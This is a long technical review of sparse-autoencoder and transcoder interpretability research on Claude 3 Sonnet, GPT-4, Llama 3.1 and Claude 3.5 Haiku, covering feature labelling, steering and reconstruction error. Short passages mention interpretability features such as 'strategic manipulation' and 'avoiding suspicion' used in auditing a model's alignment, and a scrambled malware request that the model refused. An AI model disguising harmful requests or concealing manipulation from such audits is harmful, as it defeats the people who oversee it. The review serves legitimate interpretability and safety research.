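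They chose other favourable conditions too. Their model was small, so it probably had fewer concepts to find, and they trained it on far more text than a model of its size would normally get, hoping this would make its representations cleaner. The features they found mostly concern scripts, file formats, and particular words in particular contexts. Because the model can do little more than predict the next token from nearby text, they could not use it to look for a feature for a false belief or a plan, or to test whether such a feature would be as easy to read as one for Arabic script.

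Training the autoencoder might also cost more than training the original model. By their estimate, an autoencoder with a hundred features per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

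## Claude 3 Sonnet: millions of features from a deployed model

The experiments on small models left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people use. Eight months after the one-layer result, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Sonnet was the medium-sized model in a family that Anthropic had released that March. The researchers used the version that Anthropic was offering to customers at the time, which had already been trained as a chat assistant. Anthropic does not disclose the model's size.

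### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream at one point halfway through the model, rather than on the outputs of MLP neurons as Bricken and colleagues had. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so an autoencoder for it takes less compute to train. The group also expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract concepts. They suspected that a large model may compute a single concept across several layers. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all the earlier blocks, so an autoencoder trained on it can pick up the combined result.

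The autoencoder has the standard form, with a cut-off at zero and a sparsity penalty, apart from one change. The decoder's columns can have any length, and the penalty takes the length into account:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on the activation vector x, and dᵢ is the feature's column. Halving the strength and doubling the column's length leaves the penalty unchanged, so training can no longer reduce the penalty that way.

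The group trained three dictionaries on text similar to the model's training data, without images or chat transcripts. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

About 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were therefore ever active in the sample. On an average token, fewer than 300 features are active, which is less than one in 40,000 of those 12 million.

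In all three cases the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance of the originals. The usual formula for this share is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect autoencoder would score 100%, and one that produced x̄ for every token would score 0%. Up to 35% of the variance lay outside the features, a gap that researchers studied more closely in GPT-4.

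### What activates a feature

Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic script feature with a program that recognises the characters. No program recognises every way of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues had a larger language model, Claude 3 Opus, do the checking. For each feature they took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it, from the whole range of strengths, and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the feature's description fitted each one:

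- 0: the description has nothing to do with the text.
- 1: it relates to the wider text, but only vaguely or at some distance from the active tokens.
- 2: it relates loosely to the active tokens, or to the text close to them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active text.

They report ratings for four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The descriptions fitted very well where the features were strongly active, but less well where they were weakly active. For example, the bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and other sights in San Francisco, and the transport feature responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put a part through. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to describe, and say they are not representative of the rest.

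These ratings measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active) but not sensitivity (whether the feature is active when the concept is present). Huang and colleagues had tested GPT-2 XL's neurons for both, and many had failed both. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the group checked sensitivity only in a basic way. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, removed any English, and found that the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on every sentence. They say a proper test is difficult because nobody has an unbiased way to generate text about a concept.

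Even so, the check rules out an uninteresting explanation. A feature that merely detected the letters of "Golden Gate" would not respond to a Greek sentence. The feature is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. When the group gave the model such a photograph and set aside the features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature came first. (They selected the images by hand.)

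"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether the feature for errors in code had a simpler description. The feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence, which suggests it was not a general feature for typing errors. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs in code, so it was not limited to misspellings. These tests are better evidence than a list of top examples, because each one could have shown that the description was wrong.

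### Forcing a feature on

In the other test, the researchers hold a feature at a chosen value while the model runs, which they call clamping, and see whether the model's output changes to match the feature's description.

1. They split the activation vector x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error.
2. In the reconstruction, they replace the feature's strength fᵢ(x) with a fixed value c.
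3. They add the reconstruction error back in unchanged and let the later layers continue from the result.

They do this at every token. They express c as a multiple of the feature's highest observed strength, and most values of c lie between −10 and 10.

With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The group also asked the model for the output of a small program that multiplies 1 by 2. With a feature for functions that add numbers at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. With the code error feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. With the same feature at minus five times its maximum, the model printed the result that a faulty program would have given without the fault.

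Such results are hard to explain if the descriptions are wrong, since the group wrote them by looking only at what activates the features. But steering establishes less about the dictionary than it may seem to. The three steps amount to

x → x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

because everything else in the reconstruction, together with the error, adds up to what was there before. The other features drop out. Successful steering is therefore evidence that one direction has a certain meaning for the later layers. It would work equally well if the rest of the dictionary were a poor description of the model, and simpler methods can also supply directions to add.

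The values of c are also a problem, because what a feature does at an exaggerated strength suggests but does not establish what it does at its ordinary strength. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature above its maximum activation in their data to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while they changed only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

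The researchers came closer to ordinary conditions when they switched features off. They gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it completes with "Sacramento". Then they set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects respond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. When they asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

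This result is the most relevant to whether the model's behaviour is opaque, because it connects interpretable features to a particular answer. The group call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps, perhaps because the model takes those steps in other layers.

### Features of the residual stream and the claim about neurons

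Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with neurons. For a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, they calculated the correlation between each feature's activation and that of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also examined 50 random features and 50 random neurons by eye, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus then wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better on average for the features.

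The result resembles the one from the one-layer model, but the logic is different. In the one-layer model, features and neurons were two descriptions of the same numbers. The features of Claude 3 Sonnet describe the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons. The evidence that neurons are opaque never came from the stream's unreadable coordinates, so finding readable directions in the stream cannot overturn it.

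If every neuron in Claude 3 Sonnet had stood for exactly one concept and added that concept's direction to the residual stream, an autoencoder might have recovered the same directions. A readable dictionary could therefore come from a model whose neurons each stand for one concept or from one whose neurons mix many, and the researchers needed the correlations between features and neurons to tell which. If most features had followed a single neuron, people could have found the same concepts by inspecting neurons, and the autoencoder would have been of little use.

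So the features themselves have no bearing on the claim that neurons are opaque, and the comparison with random neurons mildly supports it. (The correlations only look for a match between one feature and one neuron. They would look much the same whether a feature drew on five neurons or five thousand, and the residual stream also contains the output of attention blocks, which is not the work of MLP neurons at all.)

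The claim that all units are opaque is harder to defend, because one layer of a large commercial model yields many readable ones. The number of readable features is less certain than the phrase "millions of features" suggests, because the researchers examined only hundreds. A random sample of 100 is enough to estimate the readable share with a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points, so we can reasonably infer from such a sample that a large dictionary contains a great many readable features. But the sample can easily miss rare kinds of unreadable feature, and even if most features are readable, they could still leave out a good part of what the model represents.

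### Concepts without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many areas. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers searched for each concept by giving the model a phrase that named it and taking the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person decided whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. This search would have missed a feature that ranked sixth. That may matter, since in the Kobe Bryant example the Lakers feature was among the five most important for the answer but only the 70th most active across the prompt. The true coverage of the boroughs could be somewhat higher than 60%.

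The researchers repeated the search with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that coverage depended mainly on how often a concept appears in text. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was a little below one divided by the number of living features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living features.

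Information about a concept can be present even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A defender of the method can fairly say that people also describe things by combining words. But a researcher who searches the dictionary for New York City would find no feature with that label, and would have to know which combination to look for. Information about a missing borough could also be in the reconstruction error, which has no labels to search.

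The researchers think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, if a complete set exists. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. They also had no independent standard for a good dictionary, and they could not say how closely a low loss matches their goal of finding readable units that explain the model.

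### A replication on Llama 3.1

Outsiders have no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so they cannot repeat the experiment on that model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated its main steps on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used existing autoencoders from Llama Scope, one for the residual stream after each of the 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

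Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and to the corresponding words in its German and Japanese translations. It did not respond to some specialist words, such as "ristretto". When they wrote sentences to match the four levels of Anthropic's rating scale, the feature's activation rose with each level. The unaltered model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but it wrote about coffee when they forced the feature's activation up. When they forced it down, the model stopped mentioning coffee, even after a sentence about something that Swedes have at breakfast and grows mainly in Brazil. Features for sadness, lists and phrases such as "would have" passed similar tests.

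Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responds to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for "Morocco" also responds to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responds to photographic exposure.

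Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or cafés. For each one, the researchers chose ten terms specific to its label, then measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own, but did respond to "cup of poison".

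The effect of steering depended heavily on its strength. At strength 1, a feature for tennis changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model wrote about tennis only at strength 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced text about coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. These strengths are not multiples of the feature's maximum, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's. Steering with features in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while features in late layers had little effect.

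Ronge and colleagues hand-picked their examples, as Anthropic had picked the Golden Gate Bridge, and they say they lacked the resources for a representative test, so we can't estimate from their paper what share of features is badly labelled. Their dictionaries were also at least 32 times smaller than Anthropic's, and one feature in a small dictionary may have to cover several things. Their argument does not depend on how common bad labels are, however. They hold that a method for safety-critical use should not fail in ways this easy to find, and that researchers should prioritize reliably predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internals. That is a reasonable standard for a safety tool, but the claim that all units are opaque is not about reliability, and the features that passed are still evidence against it.

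### Why strong activations make poor labels for weak ones

To label a feature, people and labelling programs commonly start with the text on which it is most active. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a sample. On 100 of them its strength is 10, and the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. On the other 9,900 its strength is 0.5, and the text is about various other subjects. The 20 strongest examples all mention the bridge, so the label will too, and it will be wrong for 99% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

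The numbers are invented, but real cases exist. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that was active on almost 97% of all tokens. Even the one-layer model's generally reliable Arabic script feature was right only a quarter of the time when it was barely active. The "coff" feature may have got its label in a related way. Ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins, so a labeller who sees a few examples could easily see only coffee.

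Templeton and colleagues reply that weak activations probably don't mean much, because a feature changes the activation vector most where it is strongest. They report that setting weak activations to zero can make a feature more specific without much loss in reconstruction. Some weak activations may still be informative, for example if activation strength represents the model's confidence or how central an example is. Interference between directions, as in the toy models, would also produce weak activations.

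How good this reply is depends on how one measures the activations. In the invented example, the 100 strong activations make up 80% of the total squared strength, which is roughly what matters for the reconstruction error, but only 17% of the total strength. Anyone who ignores the weak activations is assuming that the later layers ignore them too, and that assumption needs testing.

The reply also applies only within a single feature, because activation strength is a poor guide to importance across different features. In two of Anthropic's examples, one of them the Kobe Bryant sentence, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much the answer changed without it was 0.12. An estimate that also accounted for how sensitive the output was to the feature's direction had a correlation of 0.81 with that change. Ronge and colleagues take the low figure as a reason to study what features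 do to the output before asking what activates them. The figure less clearly counts against the labels, since the features that mattered for "Sacramento" had labels that made sense, even though many others were more active.

Defenders can also reply that the feature in the coffin example was mislabeled rather than opaque. "Tokens that begin with coff" is a readable description, and it predicts both what activates the feature and what happens when researchers suppress it. This reply seems correct for the claim about all units, but it gives up some of the original appeal. Anthropic's features for the bridge and for code errors are interesting because they follow a concept across languages and forms. A dictionary full of word fragments would be readable but would tell people much less about the model. A defender who changes a label after each failure also has to test the new label on fresh text,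 or no feature could ever count as unreadable.

### Dictionaries for newer models

Claude 3 Sonnet was one of the leading models of 2024 but no longer is. Most public dictionaries for recent models come from developers who also publish the models' weights. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues released 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The largest of the five dense models (those that use all their weights on every token) has 27 billion parameters, according to the news article *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026). These models are recent and capable, though not the strongest of their time.

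Anthropic still trains sparse autoencoders on its best models. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists their features among the practical tools it tried when assessing the model's alignment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder for a layer about two-thirds of the way through that model, with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These examples suggest that the method still finds readable features in much stronger models. However, Anthropic has apparently not published a survey of any of these newer autoencoders as full as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which included counts of dead features and random samples, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the examples are.

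Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as valuable for studying worrying behaviour but awkward to use, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. As one remedy, the researchers tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a Claude model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary features.

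## GPT-4 and the part of the activations left unexplained

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet did not explain up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations. Anyone who uses the features as evidence against the opacity of all units has to address this unexplained part. It may be noise, rarer concepts that a larger dictionary would pick up, or something that no sparse autoencoder can represent. OpenAI was well placed to investigate because it could train autoencoders of many sizes on one family of models and see how the error changed.

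### Sixteen million features

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected many features not yet specialized for predicting the next token. Each passage of text was only 64 tokens long, which they concede may be too short for GPT-4 to show its most interesting behavior.

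Dead features were much less of a problem for OpenAI than for Anthropic. By Anthropic's definition, only 7% of OpenAI's 16 million features were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic had from a dictionary twice the size. In experiments without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers started each feature with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that at first it detected the same direction it added to the reconstruction. They also added a small loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the autoencoder's error, which is the part of the activations the dictionary is missing.

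A feature that activates may still be hard to interpret. The researchers report that a large fraction of the feature activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. They hoped that better techniques and larger scale would fix this.

### Two ways to measure what is missing

The researchers report the reconstruction error as the share of variance left unexplained. This share is a ratio of squared lengths, so it makes the error sound smaller than it is. If an autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, for example, the error vector would typically be about 45% (√0.2) as long as the centered activation (the activation minus the average). At 65%, the lowest figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, the error would be about 59% as long. For the error to be a tenth as long, the autoencoder would have to explain 99% of the variance.

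The length of the error is also a poor measure of how much it matters. In GPT-2 small, the activation for the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others at most layers, and autoencoders reconstruct it with an unusually small relative error. Yet at those layers, substituting the reconstruction harms the model's predictions more at the first token than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model uses this long vector mainly to steer attention at later tokens.

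A more direct measure is how much worse the model predicts with the rebuilt activations in place. Researchers usually express this through the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then often compare the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

share of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_intact)

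Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with the layer set to zero and 3.35 with the reconstruction. These numbers are invented but not absurd. The share of loss recovered is 6.65 divided by 7, or 95%, yet the reconstruction raises the model's perplexity from about 20 to 28.5. The percentage is high mostly because the model performs so badly with the layer zeroed. Bricken and colleagues had warned about this in their one-layer model, where they zeroed only an MLP block. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that point, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

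By this measure, the 16-million-feature autoencoder recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote and preferred a comparison based on training compute. They found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures can describe the same increase in loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that GPT-4's loss is 2.0, that zeroing the stream raises it to 14.0, and that a tenfold cut in training compute would raise it to 2.22. If the reconstruction also gives a loss of 2.22, it recovers 98.2% of the loss, but the model performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the last small improvement takes most of the compute.

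OpenAI's figure seems more informative about opacity. Much of what separates a strong model from a weaker one presumably lies in that last improvement, so it would be odd to claim to have a readable account of GPT-4 that left it out. But the figure describes average loss, so it doesn't mean that the altered GPT-4 behaves like a smaller model in every respect, and the damage might fall mostly on certain subjects. The figure also comes from a substitution at a single layer.

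Both measures count a feature's contribution whether or not anyone can understand the feature, so the researchers ran a stricter test on GPT-2 small. A program explained each feature using short token patterns, some with wildcards. The researchers then discarded the features' true strengths, calculated new ones from the patterns alone, and passed the resulting vectors on to the later layers. These explanations accounted for more of the model than a list of which token tends to follow which. That is a low bar, but token patterns are a crude way to explain a feature and miss anything that depends on meaning. This is still one of the few tests of how much of a model the readable part alone can reproduce.

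### How the error falls as the dictionary grows

If the missing part consists of rare concepts, larger dictionaries should reduce it. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error L that remains at the end of training:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the dictionary size and k is the number of features active on each token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n at all, so it acts as a floor. Simple arithmetic with the formula gives the following shares of unexplained variance:

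| Dictionary size | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

These are predictions from the fit, not measurements. OpenAI lacked the compute to finish training the 16-million-feature dictionary, so its actual error is presumably somewhat higher than the formula gives for its size.

The part of the error that can shrink does so slowly. Halving it takes about 70 times as many features at k = 32, and about 23 times as many at k = 128. The researchers also trained autoencoders on smaller models from the same family and found that, with k fixed, larger models need more features to reach the same error. Adding features also reduced the error more slowly in larger models, so closing the gap this way gets harder as models grow.

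The researchers had not expected an error floor, because an unlimited dictionary could in principle make no error at all. They included one because the formula fitted much better with it. Their best guess is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that some part may be unstructured noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained autoencoders on random vectors with 768 coordinates, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. Each doubling of the dictionary cut the error by roughly 3% on the random vectors, compared with about 16% on the real activations. A component whose error shrinks this slowly would look like a floor over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

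This means noise could explain the floor, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain any. The floor is an extrapolation, and the bottom row of the table is much weaker evidence than the rows above it.

Researchers can also reduce the error by letting more features be active at once, but this makes the features harder to interpret. The effect was noticeable on GPT-2 small in dictionaries with k = 512, which contained many features that were active on a large share of all tokens. A low error therefore counts in favor of a dictionary only if the features stay sparse.

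### What the reconstruction error contains

Researchers can learn something about the error without interpreting it, by testing how well a single matrix predicts it from the activation. Suppose that an activation has three coordinates, and that the autoencoder has features for concepts along the first two but none for a concept along the third. For the activation (2, 1, 3), the reconstruction is (2, 1, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 3). A matrix that keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero gives the correct error for every activation. If the autoencoder instead has all three features but sometimes misses one because its value falls just below the cut-off, the error depends on which values fall below the cut-off, and no single matrix predicts it well.

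In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for the best such matrix for each of 329 public autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation.

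The researchers checked a mundane explanation for this. Autoencoders tend to produce vectors that are slightly too short, in this case by about 10%, and a matrix could predict that part of the error by scaling down the activation. If the matrices had done only that, the predicted errors would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5, so the matrices were also predicting another part of the error.

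They then split each error into the part the matrix predicts, called linear error, and the rest, called nonlinear error. As the dictionary grew, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed about the same across dictionaries of very different sizes, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. In four other layers it fell somewhat, though these layers had too few autoencoders to confirm the trend. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

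If the nonlinear error were just more missing concepts, a new autoencoder should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues took a dictionary of about 16,000 features, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each error. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of readability. Both differences suggest that the nonlinear error is more than missing concepts, but they are small. The autoencoder still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so it found a fair amount of structure there.

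Losing the nonlinear error also hurts the model's predictions, by about as much as its size would suggest. When the researchers added either part of the error back into the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much of the activation that part restored.

To explain these results, they propose that the error has three sources:

error = missing concepts + dense part + introduced error

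The missing concepts are directions that the dictionary has not learned. The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few directions, such as noise. The introduced error arises when the autoencoder learns a direction slightly wrong or estimates a strength incorrectly. They suggest that the linear error is mostly missing concepts and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

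The researchers could check these estimates only on artificial data, because nobody knows the true concepts in Gemma. They used an autoencoder's reconstructions in place of real activations, so they knew exactly which directions made up the data. Then they hid some of the features and added random noise, either to the input (to imitate a dense part) or to the output (to imitate introduced error). Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. But the method failed when they built the artificial data from random directions instead of learned ones. It evidently depends on how the directions are arranged, and real activations may differ from both kinds of artificial data.

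Their explanation matters for the argument about opacity because it means the error can stop shrinking even if the model contains nothing unreadable. When the autoencoder itself introduces the error, the concept may still be represented in the activation along a clear direction.

One experiment weakens the simplest explanation, that the nonlinear error comes from the encoder's quick estimates of feature strengths. It kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best strengths. If the encoder were the cause, this should have removed much of the nonlinear error. The total error fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. The directions could still be wrong, which no choice of strengths would fully correct. Features from the preceding attention and MLP blocks also predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, which suggests that some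 of it belongs to computations that an autoencoder at a single layer captures only in part.

### Errors that disturb the model more than random ones

Another test of whether the error is noise compares its effect with that of random noise. Wes Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small in 2024, replacing the model's activations with either an autoencoder's reconstruction or random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Engels and colleagues report that Gurnee called such errors pathological.

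The geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains part of this. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along any particular direction, so a random error barely changes any one concept. If an autoencoder fails to rebuild a concept, the error points along the direction that later layers use, so it does more damage than a random error of the same length.

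Two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and later by Lee and Heimersheim, moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations instead of in a random direction. Such differences lie along directions in which the model's activations vary. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared against this baseline, so the autoencoder's errors disturb the model about as much as other realistic changes of the same size.

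So "pathological" was probably too strong. But the follow-ups don't show that the errors are harmless, and they fit poorly with the idea that the errors are only unstructured noise, which should have behaved like Gurnee's random points.

### Error nodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The missing part becomes a more practical problem when researchers try to trace how a model reaches an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a method for this that uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. While an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its sparse features can replace the neurons. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

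The researchers first replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with 10 million such features and ran the result on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. To exclude easy prompts, they tested only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Replacing the MLP blocks in every layer is also harder than OpenAI's substitution at one layer, because each layer adds its own error to those passed on from earlier layers.

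The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token. Its normalized error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's transcoder, which had only 88 active features. The more capable model's activations were again harder to reconstruct, even with three times as many features.

Because the replacement drifts away from the original, the researchers don't study it directly. They make a separate version for each prompt:

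1. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's prediction.
2. They add these differences back in as fixed vectors, called error nodes.
3. They hold the attention patterns (which tokens the model looks at from each position) at their values in the original model.
4. They draw a graph of how strongly each active feature, input token and error node affects the later features and the output.

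The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original only because the researchers added back the part of the activations that the features left unexplained. Error nodes represent this part in the graph. They influence other nodes but receive no input from them, so influence can't be traced back any further. In one example graph, the researchers traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens and the other 39% to error nodes.

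Tracing can also fail on the prompts people most want to understand, such as those written to disguise a harmful request. In one prompt, someone asks for malware that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not find out how the model had recognized the request. They note that the prompt is unlike ordinary text and that a transcoder is likely to do badly on it.

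The method can also work very well. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The graph contained a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This goes further than the Kobe Bryant example from Claude 3 Sonnet, because the researchers could follow links between features as well as test them one at a time. The graph also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route accounts for only part of how the model reached its answer.

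The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is subjective and based on whatever prompts interested the team, and it does not mean that the features cover a quarter of the model.

Some failures do not come from reconstruction error and would remain even with a perfect dictionary for the MLP blocks. Since the researchers freeze the attention patterns, their graphs cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

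A small error also doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original. When the researchers perturbed both at the same place, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and agreed much less after more layers. The graphs are therefore hypotheses about the original model, which the researchers test by changing its features, as they did with Texas.

### A shrinking remainder or a different kind of structure

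The optimistic reading of these results is that the error will shrink as dictionaries grow and training improves. Another reading is that the error contains structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, add that people may still be bad at training autoencoders, or may have to accept more active features per token.

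The optimistic reading, that the error consists of concepts the dictionary is missing, explains a good deal. The error falls as dictionaries grow, and much of it lies along consistent directions, as missing concepts would. When Templeton and colleagues searched for London boroughs and chemical elements, the absent concepts were mostly the rarer ones, which also fits this reading. Still, the remainder is not small in practice, because halving the part that shrinks takes dozens of times as many features.

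The evidence for the pessimistic reading is less direct. It includes OpenAI's floor, which is an extrapolation, and the nonlinear error, which stays constant in some layers and may come from the autoencoder. The best support is that some models represent certain concepts along circles, which no single direction can capture. But a few such cases don't show that curved structure makes up much of the error. On present evidence, a large part of the error probably consists of concepts that nobody has found yet, and it is unclear what the rest is.

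If the optimistic reading is right, the unexplained part consists of readable units that are hard to find, and the claim that all units are opaque is wrong about that part. If the other reading is right, the claim may be true of some part of the computation, at least for units that are single directions. On either reading, defenders of sparse autoencoders can't say that the features found so far account for what GPT-4 computes at the layer OpenAI studied, because replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction worsens the model's predictions too much.

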